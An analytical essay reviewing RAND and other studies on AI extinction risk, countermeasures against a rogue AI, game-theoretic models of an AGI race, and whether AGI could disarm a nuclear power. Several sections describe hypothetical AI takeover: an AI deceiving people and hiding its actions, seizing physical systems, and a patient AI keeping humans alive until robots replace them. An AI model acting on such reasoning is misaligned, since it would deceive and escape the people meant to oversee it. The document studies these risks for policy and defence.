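Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. The team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce the risk, so they decided to examine how an AI could cause extinction.

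The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation or the death of most of humanity as extinction.

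A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The team examined three.

A government might use AI in its nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who control nuclear weapons, or it might gain control of the weapons itself. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The world's nine nuclear-armed states have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI fired all of them, they could not hit everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the nuclear winter.

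The researchers were less sure about pathogens. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they wrote that they could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them too.

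**Geoengineering** is the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since some people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental, since the gases would be dangerous no matter who made them.

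The result is less reassuring than Vermeer's summary that extinction would be very hard to cause. The team dismissed one of three scenarios, left another open, and found that the third might refute the hypothesis.

They still thought extinction so difficult because even a tiny fraction of the world's population is a lot of people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent would leave about 820,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, which means this disease would leave more than a hundred times as many as needed. If it killed 99.999 per cent, 82,000 would survive, and at 99.9999 per cent, about 8,200 would. If one person in a thousand escaped infection, more than eight million would survive however deadly the disease was.

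The total makes the survivors' position look better than it would be. If the deaths were evenly spread, a city of a million would have about a hundred people left and a town of ten thousand would have one. They would have to find one another and feed themselves. The researchers warned that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction might follow even if the first disaster left enough people to continue the species. They also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone.

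### Four things an AI would need

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would still have survivors to find after society collapsed.

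According to the researchers, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, so people could prevent extinction by denying it just one. Governments can also use the list to decide what to watch for. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND warned that a software update might one day let a hostile AI act physically through millions of robots. A government that had read the extinction study would recognise this as progress towards the second and fourth items.

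The first item is the most doubtful. The researchers argued that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for a plot that requires years of concealment. But people have driven many species extinct without meaning to, by clearing the land those species lived on. A powerful AI might do the same to people if it wanted land and energy for something else and did not care what happened to them. None of the three scenarios takes this form, and the researchers limited their conclusion accordingly, saying that extinction would require intent "in the three scenarios examined in this study".

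RAND's method has much in common with Kahn's. The researchers took what people usually discuss as a single horror and broke it into outcomes and obstacles, which led to practical advice. Vermeer recommended cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the dangerous gases, watching more closely for pandemics, and funding AI safety research. All of these would be worth doing even if no AI ever attacked people.

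Vermeer also argued, more contentiously, in Scientific American that people should not stop developing AI as a precaution. Stopping would make sense only if they cared little about its benefits, Vermeer wrote, and they care a great deal. But weighing those benefits against the danger requires some idea of how likely the danger is, which the team had declined to estimate. Showing that AI would find it difficult to kill everyone does not show that this is improbable, particularly when the AI may be cleverer than the researchers.

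The old objection to Kahn applies here too. An official who hears that people are very hard to exterminate may let developers take more risks. Public concern, however, has grown since the study came out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger."

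### How many deaths a takeover needs

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of these dangers, replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom need to kill the people they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The same proportion of today's world population, roughly one in 8,000, would be about a million people, whereas RAND's researchers were looking for a way AI could kill more than eight billion.

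The Observatory argued that an AI would similarly need only to show its strength and break people's ability to resist. It might not need much violence if it could manipulate what people read and believe, or steal money and use it to hire them. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and at any speed. In the discussion below the essay, the Observatory's side added that there would be "no hurry", since an AI in control would probably stay in control.

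The Rotterdam figures leave out much of what caused the surrender. The Dutch had been fighting for four days, a German army was inside the country, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch also knew whom they were surrendering to and could expect most of the population to live. An AI with no army would have to make its threat believable in some other way, and people who thought it meant to kill them all would have no reason to give in.

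In another respect, the example understates the danger. The Dutch got their country back in 1945 because foreign armies defeated Germany. If an AI took control of the whole world, there would be nobody outside its control to defeat it.

In RAND's defence, a commenter on the Observatory's essay fairly pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited the study to methods capable of causing extinction, and had offered no comfort about nuclear war. Some people claim that a superintelligence could quickly kill everyone, and checking this is useful even if other disasters are more likely. But the study's limits also mean that its findings offer no reassurance about loss of control. A takeover of the Rotterdam kind needs only two of the four items on RAND's list, control of some physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive. The AI would not need to aim for extinction, and it could manage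 for a long time without the ability to maintain itself if it kept people alive to run the power stations.

The Observatory also objected to the choice of scenarios. RAND's team took three known dangers and asked how an AI might exploit them. The Observatory saw no reason for a superintelligence to confine itself to these three, since it would by definition be far better than the team at finding other methods.

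How much this weakens the study depends on the obstacle. The size of the nuclear arsenal would not limit an AI that found a cleverer method, but the dispersal of humanity would hinder any method, because it would still have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in isolated villages. One commenter argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked the Observatory for a concrete counterexample. The Observatory's side replied that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill the other, or have a few people build weapons for use against everyone. Both examples assume that the AI has already taken over, and the killers would still have to reach the isolated villages, though they would have plenty of time. RAND's work can therefore show that certain routes to extinction are difficult and that any route has to overcome dispersal, but it cannot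 show that no easier route exists.

### When the enemy survives too

Kahn's recovery times begin when the war ends, and he expected many leaders to stop before they had used all their weapons. According to Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation. Arms Control Wonk (2009), using Kahn as its example, criticised the Cold War literature on escalation for relying on leaders to choose rationally, which they might not do once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. But even a war that no leader could control would stop when the missiles ran out, and the survivors, though perhaps hungry and ill, could then plant crops without anyone hunting them.

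A hostile AI might keep attacking after the first disaster. Suppose that 800,000 people survive it and that their numbers would naturally grow by 2 per cent a year. If the danger is over, there are about 19 million people after 160 years. If an AI kills 5 per cent of them every year, the population instead shrinks by about 3 per cent a year, and only about 5,000 remain after 160 years. Starting with eight million survivors would delay the fall to 5,000 by only about 73 years. These rates are invented, but they show how the meaning of Kahn's first column changes. More survivors mean a faster recovery after a nuclear war, but if an AI is still attacking, they mean more time in which to defeat it. If the survivors never defeat it, the size of the starting population hardly matters.

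RAND's researchers did allow for an AI that keeps fighting, since the fourth item on their list is the ability to operate without people. An AI without that ability would depend on electricity and on chips that people make and repair. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers expected this infrastructure "almost certainly" to shut down once enough people had died. The AI would then stop too, leaving the survivors in the situation Kahn described, with a ruined country and no enemy. So an AI that still depends on human workers has a strong reason to keep many of them alive, and the comparison with Kahn becomes much weaker once robots can do that work.

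The Observatory's patient AI would wait until then. It could take control with few deaths, keep people running the power stations, and have them build the machines that would replace them. Kahn's table has no row for this case, in which hardly anyone has died but recovery may never come. People would live only as long as the AI allowed, unless they could bargain with it or defeat it.

### Three last resorts

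Shelters protect people only if someone has built them before the war. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, looks at the equivalent problem for AI. It considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, which leaves three drastic options.

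The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary buildings shield much of what is inside them and the only real test would be to do it. As a rough illustration, Vermeer calculated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. The operation would look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear states, and they might retaliate.

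The second option is to shut down the internet. By design, it has no central switch, so the US government would need to control many companies and facilities in other countries at the same time. Even then, a capable AI might find other ways to send messages, and people would lose payment systems, emergency services and much else. A shutdown would only slow the AI's spread. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

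The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue needed, and another would hunt for copies of the rogue and delete them. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. A hunter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue might have to steal computing power from one machine after another. But a hunter might be unable to win unless humans loosened their control over it, and it might then go rogue itself.

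Vermeer concluded that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important. The result is bleak partly because the study excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would require long negotiations with other countries. Governments could use many of these measures if they had made agreements and plans in advance. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games had asked for much the same preparations. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also urged governments to strengthen the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI. If nobody can steal or copy those files, an AI has fewer ways of spreading around the world.

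A government considering one of the last resorts would need estimates like Kahn's. Vermeer's condition for using the pulse was that it must harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive. To judge this, a president would have to compare the deaths from a long blackout with the deaths expected if the AI carried on. The answer would be very different for an AI trying to cause human extinction than for one that had seized a few power stations. It would also depend on whether the AI could keep running after the blackout, in which case the pulse would have harmed people without stopping the AI.

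Ross Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, has since divided such emergencies into those in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). When control can be regained, he recommends that the people in charge contain the AI and then neutralise it. Automatic circuit-breakers should cut off an AI that escaped control by accident, while an AI that is actively resisting calls for measures that escalate step by step. For cases in which control can't be regained, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to leave far fewer systems open to attack by an AI.

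## Would rival states approaching AGI be tempted to strike first?

Fear could also start a war between states that are still approaching AGI, even if no AI is out of control. At RAND in 1958, Schelling worked out the basic model of how this happens. Analysts have since built related models of an AGI race, and they disagree about whether the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone makes rivals hold back.

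### Two frightened states

Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Four numbers are enough to describe the same problem between two states. For each state, peace is worth 1, striking first is worth f, striking at the same time as the rival is worth m, and suffering the rival's first strike is worth s. The values in this table are illustrative.

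| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1 | s = 0 |
| **State strikes** | f = 0.8 | m = 0.3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, so neither wants a war for its own sake. If p is the chance that the rival will strike, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × s, and striking is worth (1 − p) × f + p × m. Striking becomes the better choice when p is higher than

p* = (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + (m − s))

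A state loses 1 − f by attacking a rival that would have kept the peace, and m − s by waiting when the rival was about to attack. With the numbers in the table, p* is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.40, so a state will hold back unless it puts the chance of its rival attacking above 40 per cent.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he argued that American policy should raise the Soviet Union's critical risk, because every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs of attack. A government with a low critical risk might rationally respond to one of these signs by launching its missiles.

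AGI could raise or lower the threshold. If it made a first strike more likely to succeed, and so raised f to 0.95, p* would fall to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14. Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power is disputed, but a government's belief that it could would be enough to lower the threshold. If a state instead became better at surviving an attack, and so raised s to 0.2 while f stayed at 0.8, p* would rise to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. If s rose to 0.3, the state would gain nothing by striking first even if it were certain of an attack. Frelinger and Mueller rely on this kind of effect when they propose riding out the arrival of AGI.

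A state will also value peace less if it expects its rival's AGI to dominate it within two years. If the value of peace falls from 1 to 0.85 and the other values in the table stay the same, p* is again about 0.14. If it falls below 0.8, the state does better by striking even when it is sure that the rival would never attack. This would be a preventive attack, and reassurance about the rival's present intentions would not remove the motive for it. Ellsberg warned in 1960 that nuclear weapons on both sides do not guarantee that peace is worth more than a successful first strike.

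Ellsberg also gave an example of how a weapon meant to deter an enemy can lower that enemy's threshold for striking first. Suppose the United States puts slow-reacting missiles on unprotected sites in Europe. They add little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union can destroy them at the start of a war, but they would do a lot of damage in an American first strike. Soviet leaders therefore have more to fear from waiting, and weaker evidence of an American attack is enough to make them launch. An AI system that could cripple an enemy's command networks but ran in a few exposed data centres would give that enemy the same reason to strike first.

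### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling used a two-player game to test whether mutual fear could build into an attack. He made peace worth 1 to each player, a successful first strike 0.5, simultaneous attacks 0 and suffering a first strike −0.5, so attacking was the better choice only if the other player was more than 50% likely to attack. Each player also had some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both knew these chances.

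Schelling found that the players' fear of each other either leaves war no likelier than their mistakes alone would make it, or makes it certain. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both can see that this is too low to justify a deliberate attack, so both wait. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first player, knowing this, attacks as well.

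Fear builds up when governments depend on imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A frightened government will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to go to war over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

Suppose each state's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus half of its rival's chance. Each chance raises the other until both settle at 4 per cent. If the states are more nervous, and each adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance instead of half, both chances settle at 20 per cent. A state with a critical risk of 40 per cent would still wait, but one whose critical risk had fallen to 14 per cent would attack on purpose. Nervousness and a tempting first strike are therefore much more dangerous together than either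 is alone.

An AGI race would probably produce many false alarms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use could come from a breakthrough or just from a popular new product.

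### RAND's stability index

Late in the Cold War, RAND analysts used missile numbers to measure the temptation to strike first. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler set out the method in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. For each side, the method compares how badly it would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and struck second.

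An invented example shows how an index of first-strike stability works. Suppose each state has 1,000 valuable targets, and an attack with N weapons destroys a fraction 1 − e^(−N/1000) of them. A state that strikes first loses 39 per cent of its targets to retaliation from its rival's 500 surviving weapons. If it waits and the rival strikes first with 2,000 weapons, it loses 86 per cent. Dividing the first loss by the second gives 0.46. The rival's ratio is the same, and multiplying the two gives an index of 0.21. An index of 1 would mean that neither side could reduce its losses by striking first. If better basing allowed 1,800 of each side's weapons to survive a first strike, the index would be 0.93. Fuller versions also include how much each side cares about damaging the other.

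In an earlier RAND study, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used the method and found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They warned that cutting the number of weapons, a popular goal of arms control, would do little for stability and might even reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

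Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, then found that nationwide missile defences would generally make a first strike more tempting. In the invented example, suppose each state can shoot down 400 incoming weapons. A state that strikes first now faces only 100 weapons in return and loses less than 10 per cent of its targets, while a state that waits faces 1,600 and loses 80 per cent. The index falls from 0.21 to about 0.01. Defences help most against retaliation that a first strike has already weakened, so an AGI that made missile defence work could be destabilising even if its owner only wanted to protect its cities.

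Nobody can calculate such an index for AGI yet, because there is no agreed count of the weapons or estimate of the damage each would do. The index also describes two forces on a single day, while a state in an AGI race would worry at least as much about the forces it might face a year later. Kent's 2008 RAND memoir includes the maxim "Do Not Treat the Adversary as Static."

### Root's games

Root models the AGI race between the United States and China as a series of increasingly complicated games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, which would have given them the fastest economic growth.

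Some invented payoffs will make the later games easier to follow. Suppose two states get 10 each if they cooperate and 5 each if they sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Each state then does better by sabotaging its rival, getting 12 instead of 10 if it expects the rival to cooperate and 5 instead of 2 if it expects sabotage.

Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Wonder weapons raise the reward for getting ahead. Preemption adds Schelling's problem, because a state now has to worry about its rival's fears as well as its ambitions.

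More surprisingly, repetition doesn't sustain cooperation in Root's model. Game theorists usually expect it to help, because players who meet again can punish betrayal. In the invented game, a state that commits sabotage gains 2 now but gives up 5 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating for good. Cooperation can then last if each round has at least a 29 per cent chance of being followed by another. If a decisive weapon raises the reward for successful sabotage from 12 to 40, that chance has to be at least 86 per cent. A weapon that lets one state dominate the other may also end the game before the rival can punish the sabotage. These effects may explain Root's result.

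Of the additions to the model, only shared existential risk could make cooperation possible. Root's last model includes dangers that build up as the race goes on, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others. These could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the invented game, suppose every act of sabotage makes the race more reckless, and the added danger lowers both states' payoffs by 2.5. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 9.5, less than the 10 from cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile rival still yields slightly more than tolerating it (0 against −0.5). Each state will therefore cooperate if it trusts the other to do so.

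This depends on the danger being large compared with the prize. If successful sabotage had a payoff of 40, the added danger from each act would have to reduce the payoff by more than 30 before cooperation became attractive. At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of reaching AGI first.

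### When waiting doesn't avoid the catastrophe

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that a state already in the race will ignore the size of the catastrophe altogether. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, going first means deploying AGI before the rival does, and nobody attacks anyone. The AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, both states suffer a catastrophe of cost D. If it is safe, the runner-up receives a share S of its value. The payoffs are:

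Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Runner-up: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when it would rather be the leader than the runner-up. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the runner-up gets nothing, the state deploys whenever V is greater than I/π.

In Tan's nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and a state that waits survives, with a payoff of zero. The catastrophe then appears on only one side of the comparison, and the prize has to be worth more than

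V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 100. The nuclear attacker needs a prize worth more than 102, while the AGI developer needs one worth only 2. If D rises to 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to 1,002 and the AGI threshold stays at 2. With D at 100 and a prize of 10, the developer expects −46 from deploying and −50 from letting the rival deploy, so it deploys, although both states would be far better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

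Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100, the state sees an extra gain of 10 from deploying first, and that gain grows with D. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by several heads of AI companies, who justify racing by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

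The contrast with nuclear weapons depends on what Tan assumes will happen if a state waits. In the nuclear case, the rival waits too. In the AGI case, the rival deploys. But a real government would be unsure. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the state waits, and otherwise nothing happens. When the runner-up gets nothing, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π, which gives these values:

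| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed if D = 100 | Prize needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |

The top row shows Tan's AGI race and the bottom row shows the nuclear standoff. In the race, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. In the standoff, it would stop mattering if a government were certain of an attack, since the government would be no safer if it waited.

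Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, and notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But leaders who did not believe the warnings would have done the same. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Washington should put q well below 100 per cent, though an American sprint could prompt China to race.

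### Does the runner-up get nothing?

Tan also assumes that S is about zero, because the winner's AGI would dominate every field at once, but there are good reasons to doubt this. In RAND and Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, James Fearon points out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Other analysts think spies would soon bring the runner-up most of what the winner knew.

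Relaxing the assumption changes Tan's result less than one might expect. The threshold for deploying is I / ((1 − 2S)π), so in the example above it rises from 2 to 4 if the runner-up gets a quarter of the value, and to 10 if it gets 40 per cent. But with a 40 per cent share and D at 100, deployment would be worth its risks to the leader only if the AGI were worth 170. The runner-up's share would have to be 49.5 per cent to stop states deploying before it was in their joint interest, and the reason to go first disappears only at an equal split. So if the rival is certain to deploy, giving the runner-up a moderately large share is not enough to prevent a reckless race.

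The equation understates the pressure in one respect. Tan writes that the runner-up would lose its sovereignty, but gives it a payoff of zero when the AGI is safe, the same as if nobody deploys anything. Counting foreign domination as a loss would lower the threshold further.

Tan proposes sharing the prize by treaty and requiring developers to put up a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. In this model, monitoring reassures both states that they have time for safety work while they are far from AGI. But near the end, it may show the slower state that it is about to lose, and that state may then deploy whatever it has.

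### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, a state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause and make its system as safe as possible. The paper bases this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. The best choice also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

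A simplified version of the model has two equally advanced states. Each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. Suppose a state that pauses still has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that races.

If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.68 − 0.12C and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better when C is above 1.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C, so pausing is better when C is above 7.5. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.5, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.5 and 7.5, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which they call Trust. Above 7.5, both states pause even without trust, which they call Safe Harmony. In a fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind cuts corners to overtake it.

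Suppose a state that pauses has no chance of winning against one that races. If the rival races, racing is still worth 0.425 − 0.15C, but pausing is worth −0.15C. C therefore doesn't affect the choice, just as D didn't in Tan's model, and the state will race however bad the catastrophe would be. The two models differ on whether a cautious state can make the world safer while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues think it can, because it might still finish first with a safe system, whereas in Tan's model caution only changes who deploys the dangerous system.

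This makes the case for a moratorium weaker than it looks. A state that pauses in this model can still win the race, so its pause is more like a slow, careful programme than a ban. A state that stopped work completely under a real ban would have no chance of winning if its rival cheated. It would then be in Tan's position, and the size of the catastrophe would not deter it from racing once it expected its rival to race. A ban therefore depends more on trust, or on some way of catching cheats, than the model suggests.

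Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is greatest when the states are almost level. A smaller advantage for the winner and moderate uncertainty about who would win each make a pause easier to sustain. They argue that the catastrophe looks worse to people than it used to. More than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, and in later polling 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. But leaders decide whether to race, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

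### Risking nuclear war to stop a rival

In Tan's model, states can deploy or wait, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, they can race or pause. Neither model lets a state attack its rival's project. Rendall and colleagues do include war in their list of three dangers in an AI race: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, and Rendall and colleagues consider any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete".

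Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect war. Since Thucydides, historians and political scientists have blamed wars on one state's fear of another's growth, and an AI that improved itself could shift the balance of power far faster than economic growth ever has. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might also enter a war expecting to win, and one of them might not know that hackers had already disabled its weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries particularly about the moment when the United States or China starts to think the other is about to reach superintelligence.

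Whether a government would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AGI project depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Suppose it values the present peace at 1, life under its rival's domination at 0.3, and either nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will use AGI to dominate it, and that peace will otherwise continue. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86. If an attack would end the rival's project and restore the present peace, the government should accept up to a 14 per cent risk that the attack leads to nuclear war.

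The third danger is that the rival loses control of its AI and ruins everyone. If the chance of this is 15 per cent, the value of waiting falls to 0.85 × 0.86, or about 0.73, and the acceptable risk of nuclear war rises to 27 per cent. A shared catastrophe doesn't affect the state's decision in Tan's game, because the state can't prevent it by waiting, and it favours a pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues. But if a state can stop its rival by force, a worse catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to attack, which can make war more likely.

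These numbers are again only illustrative, and they apply only if one attack would end the project permanently. A rival would probably rebuild, and might hide the new project better. If the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project permanently, the acceptable risk of nuclear war would fall from 27 to about 15 per cent. If the attacker then built its own AGI, it would also bring back much of the danger the attack was meant to remove.

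A government might also drift into nuclear war without deciding to accept the risk. Schelling described threats that leave something to chance, in which a state starts a process that neither side fully controls and lets the danger build until the other gives way. A campaign of sabotage against data centres could work like this. If it carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each week, the risk over a year would be about 41 per cent. Several quiet months would not show that the campaign was safe. Schelling compared this mistake to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game isn't dangerous.

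The result also depends heavily on how bad domination would be. A state that could still destroy its rival's cities would have much less to fear from the rival's AGI. If the government in the example valued life as the weaker power at 0.9 instead of 0.3, and expected no one to lose control of the AI, it would accept only a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war to stop the project.

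## Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

The government in the last example would risk much less to stop its rival if it expected to remain safe as the weaker power. Its safety would depend mainly on whether it could still retaliate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that AGI's effect on nuclear deterrence therefore matters more than which country builds AGI first.

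If nuclear powers can still retaliate, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. Goldstein and Salib expect that the winner could win proxy wars and expand in places such as the South China Sea, where a nuclear threat would not be believable. They do not expect that it could safely invade a nuclear rival. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that North Korea is quite secure against invasion, though it has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea's leader would accept a very high risk to stay in power.

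If AGI cannot prevent nuclear retaliation, states have less reason to race for it or to strike a rival that is ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner cannot dominate everyone else. But if AGI does prevent retaliation, the first state to have it might soon be the only nuclear power. That state could demand tribute or annex territory, and other nuclear states would take great risks to prevent this.

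### How a disarming strike might work

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all the rival's weapons before they are launched, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

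Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the oceans are huge and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might combine clues too faint to use separately, such as sonar echoes, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the magnetic field, and the slight wake that a satellite can detect on the surface. The US Navy's success at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s is a partial precedent. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

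AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks, because American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than analysts can examine. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need the exact position. If AI shrank that area to a tenth of its size, the attacker would need roughly a tenth as many warheads. Gottemoeller warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee a nuclear response. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligence will locate the weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

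*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, describes a more detailed plan, set in the mid-2030s. The attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from just off the coast, or from orbit, arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks and strikes on the leadership delay the response further.

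Missile defence then has to stop whatever survives. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the shots are independent, firing four at each missile stops it 96 per cent of the time, but eleven missiles would use up all 44 interceptors. pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space, and that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready to strike in two to five years.

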